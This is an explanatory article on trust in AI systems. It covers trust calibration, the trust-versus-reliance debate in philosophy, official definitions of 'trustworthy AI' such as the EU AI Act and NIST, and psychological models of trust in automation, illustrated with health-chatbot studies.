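# Trust in AI Systems and How It Is Calibrated

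## What trust in an AI system is and when it is well placed

People who use an AI system mostly can't see how it works, so how far they depend on it is largely determined by how much they trust it. Engineers and psychologists have studied trust in machines since at least the 1980s. They began with industrial plant operators and pilots, and now also study people who use chatbots, driverless cars and software that carries out whole tasks on its own. They want to know how trust forms and breaks down, how it affects behaviour, and whether it matches what the system can do, a match they call trust calibration.

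A simple example illustrates most of the concepts. A man who has just started taking a new tablet asks a chatbot whether he can keep drinking grapefruit juice, and it replies, in two fluent paragraphs, that he can. Questions like his are common. KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, found in May 2026 that 29% of American adults use AI tools for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in 2024. In a survey by West Health and Gallup from late 2025, 46% of those who had used AI for health questions in the past 30 days had asked about the side effects of a medicine.

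### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The man's trust is an attitude, the extent to which he expects the answer to help him. Trustworthiness is whatever makes the chatbot and the company behind it deserve that trust, mainly how often the chatbot answers questions like his correctly and completely. Reliance is behaviour, so if he pours the juice because of the answer, he is relying on it, however much he trusts it.

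He has no direct way to find out how trustworthy the chatbot is, but researchers can test it. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini four patient questions about each of 20 cancer medicines, including one about interactions with food and other drugs. They asked each question three times and compared the answers with fact sheets from a specialist advice centre. The chatbots' statements were mostly correct, with accuracy averaging 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini. But the average answer covered only 60% (Copilot) or 69% (Gemini) of the relevant points in the fact sheets. So even for this narrow kind of question, trustworthiness depends on both accuracy and completeness, and completeness matters a good deal to someone who assumes grapefruit is safe because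 the answer doesn't mention it.

How much people trust a system can also differ from how much they rely on it. In *Trust in automation*, a review that later researchers have drawn on heavily, Lee and See (2004) argue that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. The man with the tablet may trust the chatbot and still ring the pharmacist, because the call is free. Or he may doubt the chatbot but use it because he has nobody else to ask. In an earlier KFF poll (2026), from February and March, 19% of people who had used AI for health advice said the cost of seeing a doctor or other provider was a major reason.

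The same poll shows how hard it is to infer attitudes from behaviour. Among people who had used AI for advice on their physical health, 69% trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable health information, and 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Some of that 58% may have wanted to check the chatbot's answer, but others probably went because they believed it and it worried them. Lawyers can avoid this problem. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, Williams (2026) observes that the rules deal with verification and review and barely mention trust, since law regulates conduct rather than attitudes.

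Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will further one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose by a bad one. Trust in this sense requires both uncertainty and risk. If the man had the tablet's leaflet open at a line about grapefruit, he would know the answer and would not need to trust the chatbot. If he had asked out of idle curiosity what year the tablet first went on sale, he would lose nothing by a wrong answer. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, add that without risk, it would be impossible to trust or distrust wrongly. So if participants in an experiment lose nothing by following bad advice, it is doubtful whether the experimenter has measured trust in this sense.

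Lee and See had other definitions to choose from. Some researchers equate trust with a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, others with the risky act or the exposed position that results. Lee and See's objection is practical. A person's workload and confidence in their own skill also affect what they do, and anyone who treats the act as the trust will mix these influences together. (Philosophers dispute whether a machine can be an object of trust at all, as opposed to mere reliance.)

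### Too much trust and too little

A person overtrusts a system when they trust it more than its performance warrants, and undertrusts it when they trust it less. Lee and See called undertrust "distrust". *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) studies how people handle the false statements that language models (the text-trained AI systems behind chatbots) sometimes produce. It uses "undertrust" rather than "distrust" to emphasize the opportunities that over-cautious users miss.

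The matching behaviours are overreliance, or following wrong outputs, and underreliance, or rejecting correct ones. If grapefruit does interfere with the tablet and the man drinks the juice because the chatbot said it was safe, he over-relies. If the chatbot was correct and he gives up the juice anyway, he under-relies and goes without it needlessly. Appropriate reliance is following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

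Writers in this field do not consistently distinguish trust from reliance. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* describes overtrust as excessive reliance, and Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no agreed definition of appropriate trust in the work they reviewed. The distinction matters because overtrust and over-reliance have different remedies. Someone who relies too much on a system because they are short of time needs more time, and learning the system's error rate may not help them much.

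In 1997, the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. (In debates about AI policy, "misuse" usually means malicious use instead.) They defined disuse as the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See give examples of both. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost some of the benefit.

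Disuse commonly starts with false alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley trace to designers who ignored how rare the danger was. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 10,000, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of the hours without one. Over 10,000 hours, it will sound about 100 times for nothing and about once for a real fault. An operator who learns to ignore it will be right roughly 99% of the times it sounds. This operator's low trust doesn't seem to be a mistake, since it fits the alarm's record fairly well. Whether ignoring the alarm is a mistake depends on how much harm the missed fault would do. Parasuraman and Riley also put some of the blame on designers and managers, who commit what they called abuse when they automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance. They held that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

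### Three ways in which trust can fit a system

Lee and See distinguish several ways in which trust can match a system's capability, and a person's trust can match in one way but not the others. We therefore learn fairly little about someone from hearing that they trust a system "about the right amount".

In its most familiar and narrow sense, trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is on average. Suppose a chatbot answers nine out of ten questions about food and medicines correctly. A user who expects about nine correct answers in ten has calibrated trust. One who expects ten overtrusts the chatbot, and one who expects five undertrusts it.

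Trust may also follow changes in reliability well or poorly. If the company releases a new version that gets only six in ten right, a user whose expectation drops from nine to eight and a half has adjusted far too little. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that a large range of capability corresponds to a small range of trust. They use a separate term, temporal specificity, for whether trust changes at the right moment. Sometimes trust should change because the circumstances have changed, even though the machine has not, as when fog obscures the camera's view in a driver-assistance system.

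Trust can also fit particular tasks more or less well, which Lee and See call functional specificity. Chatbots answer some kinds of medicine question much better than others. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* (2025) tested the three chatbots on Thai drug-information questions. ChatGPT was fully correct on general product information and adverse effects, but all three did badly on children's medicines, supplements and identifying a drug. With only four questions in each category, the ranking is rough. Still, a parent who has had good answers about side effects and then asks about a child's dose may well be extending that trust to a task on which the chatbot has not proved reliable.

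A user's trust can match a system's accuracy on average but be too low or too high for particular tasks. Imagine a chatbot that is right 95% of the time about side effects in adults and 55% of the time about children's medicines. A user who asks equally many questions of each kind and always expects 75% accuracy is right about the average, but that expectation is 20 points too low for side effects in adults and 20 points too high for children's medicines.

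A user can trust a system the right amount on each task and still not know which of its answers are wrong. They may know, for example, that one answer in ten is wrong but not which one. The ability to tell a system's right outputs from its wrong ones is called discrimination. In a May 2026 KFF poll, 56% of American adults were confident that they could tell true from false health information from AI chatbots, as were 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly. The poll did not test whether they could. Omissions are especially hard to catch. Williams points out that a lawyer can look up a citation that a tool has invented, but nothing in a draft points to a precedent that the tool missed, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. Similarly, a patient reading a list of drug interactions can't tell from the list that one is missing.

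### From control rooms to chatbots

The idea of calibrating trust grew out of work on operators and machines. Mehrotra and colleagues recount that interest in computer-based decision aids surged in the early 1980s, and early studies found that users tended to accept their advice even when it was clearly incorrect. Later in the decade, researchers turned to the safety of nuclear power plants. Sheridan and Hennessy had by then considered how far the designer of a control system, such as one for an oil refinery, should trust its parts. In 1987 Muir considered the operator's trust instead, extending models of trust between people to machines. According to *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of ways machines can signal their reliability, Muir proposed that users need accurate criteria for judging a machine, namely what it is competent at, how well it has done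 so far and what performance is acceptable. She also suggested making the machine's behaviour easier to observe.

Mehrotra and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

An operator in a control room typically supervised a machine with a fixed job and measurable performance. Much current use of AI is more open-ended. Calibration requires some record of right and wrong answers to compare trust with, and in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that many of the decisions people now bring to AI lack one. They imagine a hiker in fog who asks a tool which of two paths to take. The tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. But that path has no trees for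 shelter, a storm intensifies, and the hiker slips on wet ground and injures their head. The tool could be trusted about distance, but distance was probably the wrong basis for the choice. Benk and Sokol conclude that calibration suits problems whose options and outcomes people can list in advance, and that researchers misapply it elsewhere. One reason they give is that an AI system may change its user's goals during use, which also changes the standard for judging the system.

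This argument limits the idea of calibration more than it refutes it. A pharmacist can look up whether grapefruit interferes with a tablet, so a chatbot's accuracy on such questions can guide how far to trust it. But no accuracy figure can determine how far to trust it on whether a patient should put up with the tablet's side effects for another year, because that answer can't be looked up.

Chatbots can produce inaccurate yet convincing answers, as Sametinger and colleagues note, so a user may not be able to tell that a fluent answer is wrong. A chatbot's ability also varies across the many tasks people give it, which makes good results on one task weak evidence about the next. Companies also update their systems often, so trust that was well calibrated to published tests may not fit the current version. Sametinger and colleagues collected their answers in June 2024, from Gemini 1.5 Flash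 and a version of Copilot built on GPT-4, and published the results in June 2026, by which time newer models had overtaken both. Williams finds the same weakness in tests of legal AI, which cover particular tools at single points in time.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers bring several kinds of evidence to these questions. Conceptual argument can expose a confused definition or a standard that does not apply, as Benk and Sokol try to do, but it cannot establish how people behave. Psychological theories and formal models yield predictions about how trust changes after a success or a failure, which then need testing. Questionnaires and behavioural measures provide data for the tests, so long as they capture trust and not something related, such as liking or habit. Controlled experiments are the best guide to causes, because the experimenter can fix a system's accuracy and vary one thing at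 a time, though the setting is often artificial. When Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 publications on calibrating trust, they counted 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies (some publications contained both) and no field studies, and at least 29 of the laboratory studies recruited students. Observation of systems in use, through car cameras or software logs for instance, captures behaviour with real stakes, but researchers must infer the reasons for it. Surveys reach whole populations and record the attitudes people report, but cannot show by themselves whether a system deserves those attitudes. Assessing calibration directly takes independent evidence of how the system performs. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) did not measure performance and relied on users' own judgments of how well their trust matched it.

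## Philosophical arguments about trusting machines, and what policy calls trustworthy AI

Lee and See's definition lets a person trust a machine in the same sense as they trust another person. Many philosophers think this confuses trust with reliance. On their view, people can rely on a machine but can trust only each other, or perhaps organisations. If they are right, "trust in AI" is at best a loose name for reliance, and governments that call for "trustworthy AI" want a property that no machine could have.

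### The case for mere reliance

Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguished trust from reliance at a time when moral philosophers had written little about trust. In one of her examples, Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Baier thought people who trust are open to betrayal because they depend on someone's goodwill, and not just on that person's habits, fears or interest in profit. She also noted that people can continue to rely on others after they stop trusting them. After a poisoning scare, shoppers who no longer trust one another still have to buy food, and they may rely on new security guards to deter poisoners.

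Later philosophers mostly kept the contrast between trust and reliance but disagreed about what trust adds. Richard Holton linked trust to a stance that people take towards one another, in which praise, blame and feelings of betrayal make sense. Karen Jones described it as optimism about someone's goodwill and competence, plus an expectation that they will be moved by the thought that you are counting on them. Katherine Hawley based trust on commitment instead of motives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch by mistake and ends up feeding you. You rely on the leftovers, but you have no grounds for complaint when there are none. If the two of you regularly eat together and have talked over tomorrow's lunch, you may well have grounds, because your colleague has made something like a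 commitment.

Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies these accounts to AI. He grants that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and make themselves vulnerable to it. But the system feels nothing, so it can't be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it, and it can't bear responsibility for what it does. If trust required only a rational prediction, people could trust AI, but Ryan thinks that describes reliance. Hatherley's *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about medicine, comparing trust in an AI to trust that the sun will rise. If a diagnostic system makes an error and a patient dies, people will blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, and it would seem misguided to blame the system.

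The argument has three premises:

- Trust is more than reliance, because it leaves a person open to betrayal and not only to disappointment.
- Nothing can betray us unless it can have goodwill towards us, or can make a commitment and bear the blame for breaking it.
- AI systems have no goodwill, make no commitments and cannot bear blame.

### How well the premises hold up

Not everyone accepts that trust always involves more than reliance. Paul Faulkner separates affective trust, which someone can betray, from predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that the other party will do what they are relied on to do. He counts both as genuine. Ryan answers with a case from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour, but it sounds wrong to say that they trust him. The case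 suggests that trust can involve more than prediction, but it doesn't show that it always does. An engineer who writes that a pilot trusts an autopilot seems to mean only that the pilot relies on it and expects it to work.

The premise about goodwill and commitment has been harder to defend. Requiring goodwill seems too demanding, since you may trust a doctor simply for being professional, as Onora O'Neill observed. Hawley's version avoids this problem by defining trust as believing that someone has a commitment to do something and relying on them to meet it. Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, objects that people can trust without relying. For example, Ethel's friend Alice promises to water her plants while she is on holiday, but Ethel gives the job to Alistair because he has been having personal problems and it would get him out of the house. Ethel still trusts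 Alice, though she isn't relying on her. Tallant therefore replaces the reliance in Hawley's definition with a belief that one could rely on the other person if necessary. This brings Hawley's account closer to that of the psychologists, who also separate the attitude of trust from the act of relying.

In both versions, trust depends on what the person who trusts believes. Suppose a chatbot writes that it will warn a user about any clash between her medicines, and she takes this as a promise and relies on it. If the chatbot can't make commitments, her belief that it has made one is false, but her state of mind is much the same as if a pharmacist had promised. Mark Coeckelbergh makes a similar suggestion and calls it "quasi trust". Ryan replies that this is misplaced trust, which can mislead people about what AI can do and obscure the responsibility of the companies behind it. Ryan may be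 right, but the argument is then about whether trust in a machine is ever fitting, and doesn't settle whether people have it. Researchers who want to predict what people will do need to study misplaced trust as much as any other kind.

Ryan argues that AI lacks goodwill and cannot bear blame, but he limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and sets general AI aside as speculative. A current chatbot that writes software, drafts contracts and discusses side effects is not narrow in this sense. His conclusion may still hold, since being good at many tasks wouldn't by itself give a system goodwill, but defending it now requires an argument about what these systems can feel or want. Jones herself wrote in 1996 that only agents are proper objects of trust, but she included artificial agents.

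The point about blame seems stronger, though one common reason for it is weak. Ryan cites Herman Tavani's story of a future car whose robot driver refuses to run a red light when Tavani needs to get his wife to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but thinks it would be unfair to say the robot betrayed him, because its programming meant it couldn't do anything else. If that ruled out betrayal, and human choices also turned out to have prior causes, people couldn't betray each other either. A better reason is that blaming a company or hospital can lead it to compensate the victim and change its conduct, while it's unclear what blaming the software would add.

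### Trust as a refusal to question

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, disputes the idea that only agents can betray us. Climbers talk of trusting a rope, and earthquake survivors talk of being betrayed by the ground. Nguyen thinks they are describing a real form of trust, which he defines as an attitude of not questioning that something will do its job. A climber who trusts a rope is disposed both to accept immediately that it will hold and to dismiss doubts about whether it will, though strong enough evidence can still make the climber question it.

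Trust in this sense differs from reliance, because someone can rely on a thing while constantly worrying about it. A novice climber halfway up a wall relies completely on the rope but may not trust it at all. Nguyen describes a training method in which climbers repeatedly jump off from just above their last anchor until falling bores them. They already knew that modern ropes don't break in normal use, but the training gets them to stop thinking about the rope. He noticed the reverse after a head-on collision. His opinion of other drivers' goodwill hadn't changed, and he depended on them just as much, but he could no longer stop being suspicious of them.

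Nguyen explains why failure feels like betrayal by comparing it to people's reactions when their own memory or hands fail them. Memory cannot make promises, but people build it into their thinking, so when it fails they feel let down by a part of themselves. People build phones, search engines and calendars into their thinking in a similar way, which is why a phone that starts to scroll at random provokes a sharper reaction than the mere annoyance of a collapsing bookshelf.

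A critic can say that talk of trusting objects is only metaphor, and Nguyen accepts that comparing intuitions about words won't settle the question. He describes another form of trust alongside those based on goodwill and commitment, without claiming that his account should replace existing ones or that objects deserve moral criticism. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) reaches a similar view by a different route, arguing that trust in its most basic form comes before justified belief and can extend to one's own faculties, objects and artefacts.

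So the argument that people merely rely on AI may show that they cannot properly have one rich kind of trust in it, but not that everything else is mere reliance. Nguyen's account also highlights whether people still check the AI's answers, which Lee and See's definition does not emphasize. Two users may both expect a chatbot to be right nine times in ten, but one looks up every answer about medicines while the other has stopped looking anything up. Their expectations are equally well calibrated, but only the second user trusts the chatbot in Nguyen's sense. That user is also less likely to notice if the chatbot gets worse.

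### Contracts, and trust with the right cause

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) offers AI researchers a definition of trust that avoids the question of motives. It adapts the idea of contractual trust from Hawley and Tallant. Under this definition, trust in an AI system is always trust that it will keep some explicit or implicit contract, such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. The system is trustworthy *to that contract* if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system if they perceive it as trustworthy to that contract and accept vulnerability to what it does.

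Naming the contract matters even for something as simple as accuracy. A model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay can be right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, and still be worth trusting in some cases. Suppose it is right about 90% of applicants from one group and 10% of applicants from another group of equal size. A loan officer who knows this can tell when to follow the model, even though its overall accuracy is still 50%. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right outputs from its wrong ones, which is close to what the previous section called discrimination.

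They call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing how well the system can keep the contract would, at least in theory, change the trust. Suppose a user trusts a system's predictions because its interface looks polished. Firms with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the user may well be trusting a good model. But if the model got worse behind the same interface, the user would trust it just as much, so the trust is unwarranted even while the model is good. Mehrotra and colleagues likewise expect warranted trust to be mostly appropriate but note that appropriate trust need not be warranted. Some writers use "warranted" and "calibrated" interchangeably, which hides the fact that a user's trust can be at the right level for a reason unrelated to the system's quality.

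Researchers could apply the definition by measuring people's trust, secretly making the system better or worse, and then measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted, but people need a chance to notice that the system has changed. If trust doesn't change after the system gets worse, it may have depended on the interface, or the errors may have been a kind that users couldn't detect.

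Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust arises when a user understands how the system reasons and finds that this matches their own idea of good reasoning. A layperson with no view about how to diagnose a tumour can't gain trust this way, however simple the model. Extrinsic trust comes from evaluating the system's behaviour through expert opinion, results in use or performance on test sets. This trust is warranted only if the evaluation is sound and resembles the cases the user will bring. Most people who ask a chatbot about medicines have to depend on this kind of evidence. *Trust in AI* (2022) builds on the idea by estimating how likely a system is to fulfil a given contract, based on evidence about its behaviour. Whoever deploys the system would consider both this estimate and the possible harm when deciding how much to involve a human.

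This is a weaker reply to Ryan than it first looks. Jacovi and colleagues use "AI" to mean automation to which the user attributes intent, and they concede that without that attribution the attitude may count as reliance. Ryan can answer that a user who attributes intent to software is mistaken. Tallant also defined contractual trust as a relation between two *agents*. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation, but they place that obligation on the developer rather than the AI.

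### Trust in the people behind the system

This points to a view that Ryan himself finds acceptable, that trust in AI is really trust in the people and organisations that build and run it. People who buy through eBay rely on its website and recommendation algorithms, but they trust the company, or the people in it, to run honest auctions and deal with fraud. Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation is itself an object of trust or just a complicated collection of people, but either way, someone can be held to account. Sanford Goldberg treats designed objects similarly, so that anger at a broken phone is really anger at its manufacturer.

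Nguyen gives two reasons to think this account is incomplete. First, some systems, including those built with machine learning, are now beyond their makers' ability to understand or control. Second, questions about an object often differ from questions about its maker. For example, a climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know what has happened to that rope, not whether its manufacturer had good intentions.

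The rope comparison only partly fits chatbots, because the company behind a chatbot can change it at any time, and the company's honesty about known faults matters for as long as people use the chatbot. But a user can rightly trust a company's intentions and still get a wrong answer about grapefruit juice. Trust in developers is probably best seen as one source of trust in the system, and a poor substitute for knowing how the system performs.

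### What turns on the dispute

The dispute over whether AI can be trusted makes little difference to deciding whether to follow a particular output. Both sides agree that people depend on AI systems, that the systems vary in reliability and that people can misjudge how reliable they are. Someone who accepts Ryan's argument could replace "trust" with "confidence" throughout the research on calibration and lose few of its findings.

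Whether we call AI trustworthy matters more when something goes wrong. Andreas Matthias has argued that nobody has enough control over machines that learn to be fairly held responsible for what they do. Ryan fears that talk of trustworthy AI makes this kind of excuse easier to use. If a fault in a self-driving car's software caused a crash, he thinks it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility on the grounds that the car made its own decisions. But the word "trustworthy" doesn't force anyone to accept that excuse, since a court can call a car untrustworthy and still make its manufacturer pay.

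Hatherley worries that if AI systems become better than doctors at diagnosis and choosing treatments, doctors may have to defer to them, and patients would then depend on something that has no obligations to them. He thinks this could leave patients with a shallower relationship even if their treatment improved. Whether this happens depends on how much doctors actually defer. Patients can still trust a doctor who explains a system's advice and takes responsibility for following it.

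### What official documents mean by "trustworthy AI"

Official bodies have nonetheless adopted the term "trustworthy AI". In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published ethics guidelines that set out seven requirements and under which trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. Ryan reports that the group acknowledged that trustworthiness is not usually a property of machines but ascribed it to AI anyway. It applied the word to the technology, the designers and organisations behind it, and the wider social and technical systems around it.

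Two later documents take a more engineering-focused approach. ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 technical report from two international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 to help organisations manage the risks of the AI they build or use. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lists promoting trustworthy AI among its purposes but doesn't define the term.

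| Document | Legal force | What it counts as trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group's guidelines (2019) | None | Human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; accountability |
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020) | None | Meeting stakeholders' expectations verifiably, through properties such as reliability, resilience, security, privacy, safety and transparency |
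| NIST framework (2023) | Voluntary | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding | No definition; high-risk systems must meet duties on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

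The lists overlap a good deal, but a system could satisfy one and not another. A chatbot that answered every medical question correctly but used enormous amounts of energy would do badly on one of the expert group's requirements, which has no counterpart among NIST's characteristics. NIST makes validity and reliability the base for everything else, so by its standard a fair and transparent system that gives wrong answers isn't trustworthy. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the result depends on who counts as a stakeholder. If only the employer buying the software does, then software that wrongly rejects job applicants could pass, as long as it did what the employer expected.

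All of these documents cover more than a user needs to know to decide whether to follow an answer. Jacovi and colleagues suggest treating each of the expert group's requirements as a separate contract, with its own evidence. Even one requirement may contain several contracts. For example, they point out that fairness has competing formal measures and that no system can satisfy them all, so a user learns little from the word "fair" until someone specifies the measure.

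The AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Its preamble cites the expert group's seven requirements as non-binding principles. The bans have applied since February 2025, and duties for the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covered. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. So most of the duties that define "trustworthy" in practice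 under the Act do not yet apply.

### Acceptable risk and empty words

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the Act equates the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. The final text supports this reading, because it requires developers to reduce a high-risk system's risks until they judge the remainder acceptable. But a system's risks can be acceptable overall while some of the people it affects have little reason to trust it. Suppose a benefits office uses software that wrongly refuses one claimant in a thousand, and officials accept this because everyone else gets paid sooner. A claimant who can't find out why she was refused, or get anyone to review the decision, has little reason to trust the software. Laux and colleagues reviewed research on trust in public institutions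 and in public-sector AI, and concluded that the EU has a simplistic idea of trust and is overselling what its rules can achieve. They doubt that regulation can reliably produce trust, and warn that people's trust may not match how trustworthy the systems are.

A defender of the Act can reply that it could only set a minimum. Legislators can require a company to test and document its system, but they can't require people to hold the right attitude towards it. This seems a fair defence of the duties, but a less convincing one of the label "trustworthy AI", because people who hear that a system meets the rules for trustworthy AI may expect more than its developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

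In April 2019, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group, wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that trustworthy AI was a marketing story invented by industry, and conceptual nonsense because only humans can be trustworthy. He was also angry that the group had watered down the "red lines" he had helped draft, which would have ruled out uses such as lethal autonomous weapons and social scoring. Hatherley agrees with him about the concept and would prefer the term "reliable AI".

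"Reliable" would be clearer for a claim about how often a system is right, but it doesn't obviously cover privacy, fairness or a company's duty to put things right, which make up much of the guidelines. The guidelines also apply "trustworthy" to designers and organisations, a use that even Metzinger and Ryan accept. Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, the word is also meaningful when applied to the technology, provided that whoever uses it says what the system is supposed to do. The complaint about industry influence doesn't depend on the concept of trustworthiness, and the Act's ban on some social scoring has since addressed part of it. Despite his objections, Metzinger thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject at the time.

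## Psychological theories and mathematical models of trust

Psychologists have mostly studied what makes people's trust in a machine rise or fall, rather than whether a machine can deserve trust. Their theories draw heavily on research about trust between people at work, particularly Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). In 2003, Lee and See found that this article had been cited far more often than any other on trust.

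### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues thought that whether an employee trusts one manager more than another depends mainly on how the employee sees each manager's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a particular area, so someone may trust an engineer's calculations but not trust him to phone an important customer. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that person finds acceptable.

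A lack of any one of these can undermine trust. Suppose a junior employee is deciding whether to tell a senior colleague about a mistake she has made. If the colleague is expert and honest but feels no attachment to her, he may use the information in whatever way helps the company most. A colleague who is fond of her but doesn't know who ought to hear about the mistake could do her just as much harm.

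People also differ in their propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter more early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from others, and benevolence to matter more later.

In this theory, people act on their trust only when it exceeds the risk they perceive, which is their sense of the stakes and odds apart from anything to do with the other party. A supervisor who trusts an employee may therefore let them handle a small account but, with the same level of trust, not the firm's largest. The outcome then changes the supervisor's view of the employee's ability, benevolence or integrity, and therefore how much the supervisor trusts them next time.

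Mayer and colleagues meant the theory for parties who seem to act by choice. They point out that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but doesn't trust the weather. Ability is easy enough to apply to software, but benevolence and integrity are harder, and Lee and See replaced all three with properties a machine can have.

### Lee and See's loop

Lee and See's counterpart to ability is *performance*, meaning what the system does and how reliably. *Process*, which corresponds to integrity, is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose*, which corresponds to benevolence, is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. In their view, software embodies its designers' intentions, though it has none of its own. For a chatbot that answers a question about medicines, performance is its record on such questions, process might be whether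 it consulted a drug database, and purpose is whether the company built it to give medical advice.

Trust then develops in a loop:

1. A person gets information about performance, process or purpose from using the system, from its display or from other people.
2. The person forms beliefs and a level of trust. Some of this is deliberate reasoning and some is sorting the system into a familiar category, but Lee and See think feelings have the most influence.
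3. Trust combines with workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of switching the system on, and the person forms an intention to rely on it or not.
4. The person acts on the intention, unless something such as lack of time prevents it.
5. What the person does affects what they observe next, and the loop starts again.

People who stop using an automated system can keep distrusting it after it improves, because they no longer see how it performs. Suppose an operator switches off an automatic pump controller after it fails, and runs the pump by hand from then on. An engineer fixes the fault that night, but the operator's trust has no reason to rise while the controller is off. A second operator who trusted the controller slightly more, and left it on, would see it working and come to trust it more. Small differences in initial trust can therefore produce large differences in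 use.

How stuck people get in their distrust depends on the type of system. Software that marks possible targets on a screen shows its results whether or not anyone acts on them, so a sceptic can keep watching. Chatbot users can also check answers without following them, but only if they ask questions, so someone who has stopped asking won't see that a new version is better. They might hear about the improvement from a friend, though such reports can mislead. Lee and See describe an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, and gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted the effect.

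The loop can also sustain overtrust. Muir and Moray found that people may monitor automation less when they trust it highly, and Lee and See infer that trust can then keep growing despite occasional faults.

Psychologists have disagreed about whether trust in machines develops in a fixed order. Muir expected operators to base their trust first on a system's predictability and last on faith in it, much as couples do with each other. In her experiment with Moray, faith was important early on, perhaps because the operators had read a description of what the automation was for. In a later replication with undergraduates, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. These inconsistent results fit Lee and See's view that there are no fixed stages and the order depends on what information people have.

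### Trust weighed against self-confidence

Lee and his supervisor Neville Moray studied the loop with a simulated pasteurisation plant that had three automatic controllers. Operators could leave each controller on or do its job by hand. Lee and Moray introduced faults, some brief and some continuing, and had the operators rate their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their manual control.

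*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four of these experiments. A fault lowered trust over several trials, and trust took time to recover. Operators weighed their trust in a controller against their self-confidence, and tended to switch to manual control when trust was low and self-confidence was high. They also monitored controllers more often when they didn't trust them. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use of the controllers. That is high for psychology, but it includes variance explained by the biases, which matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

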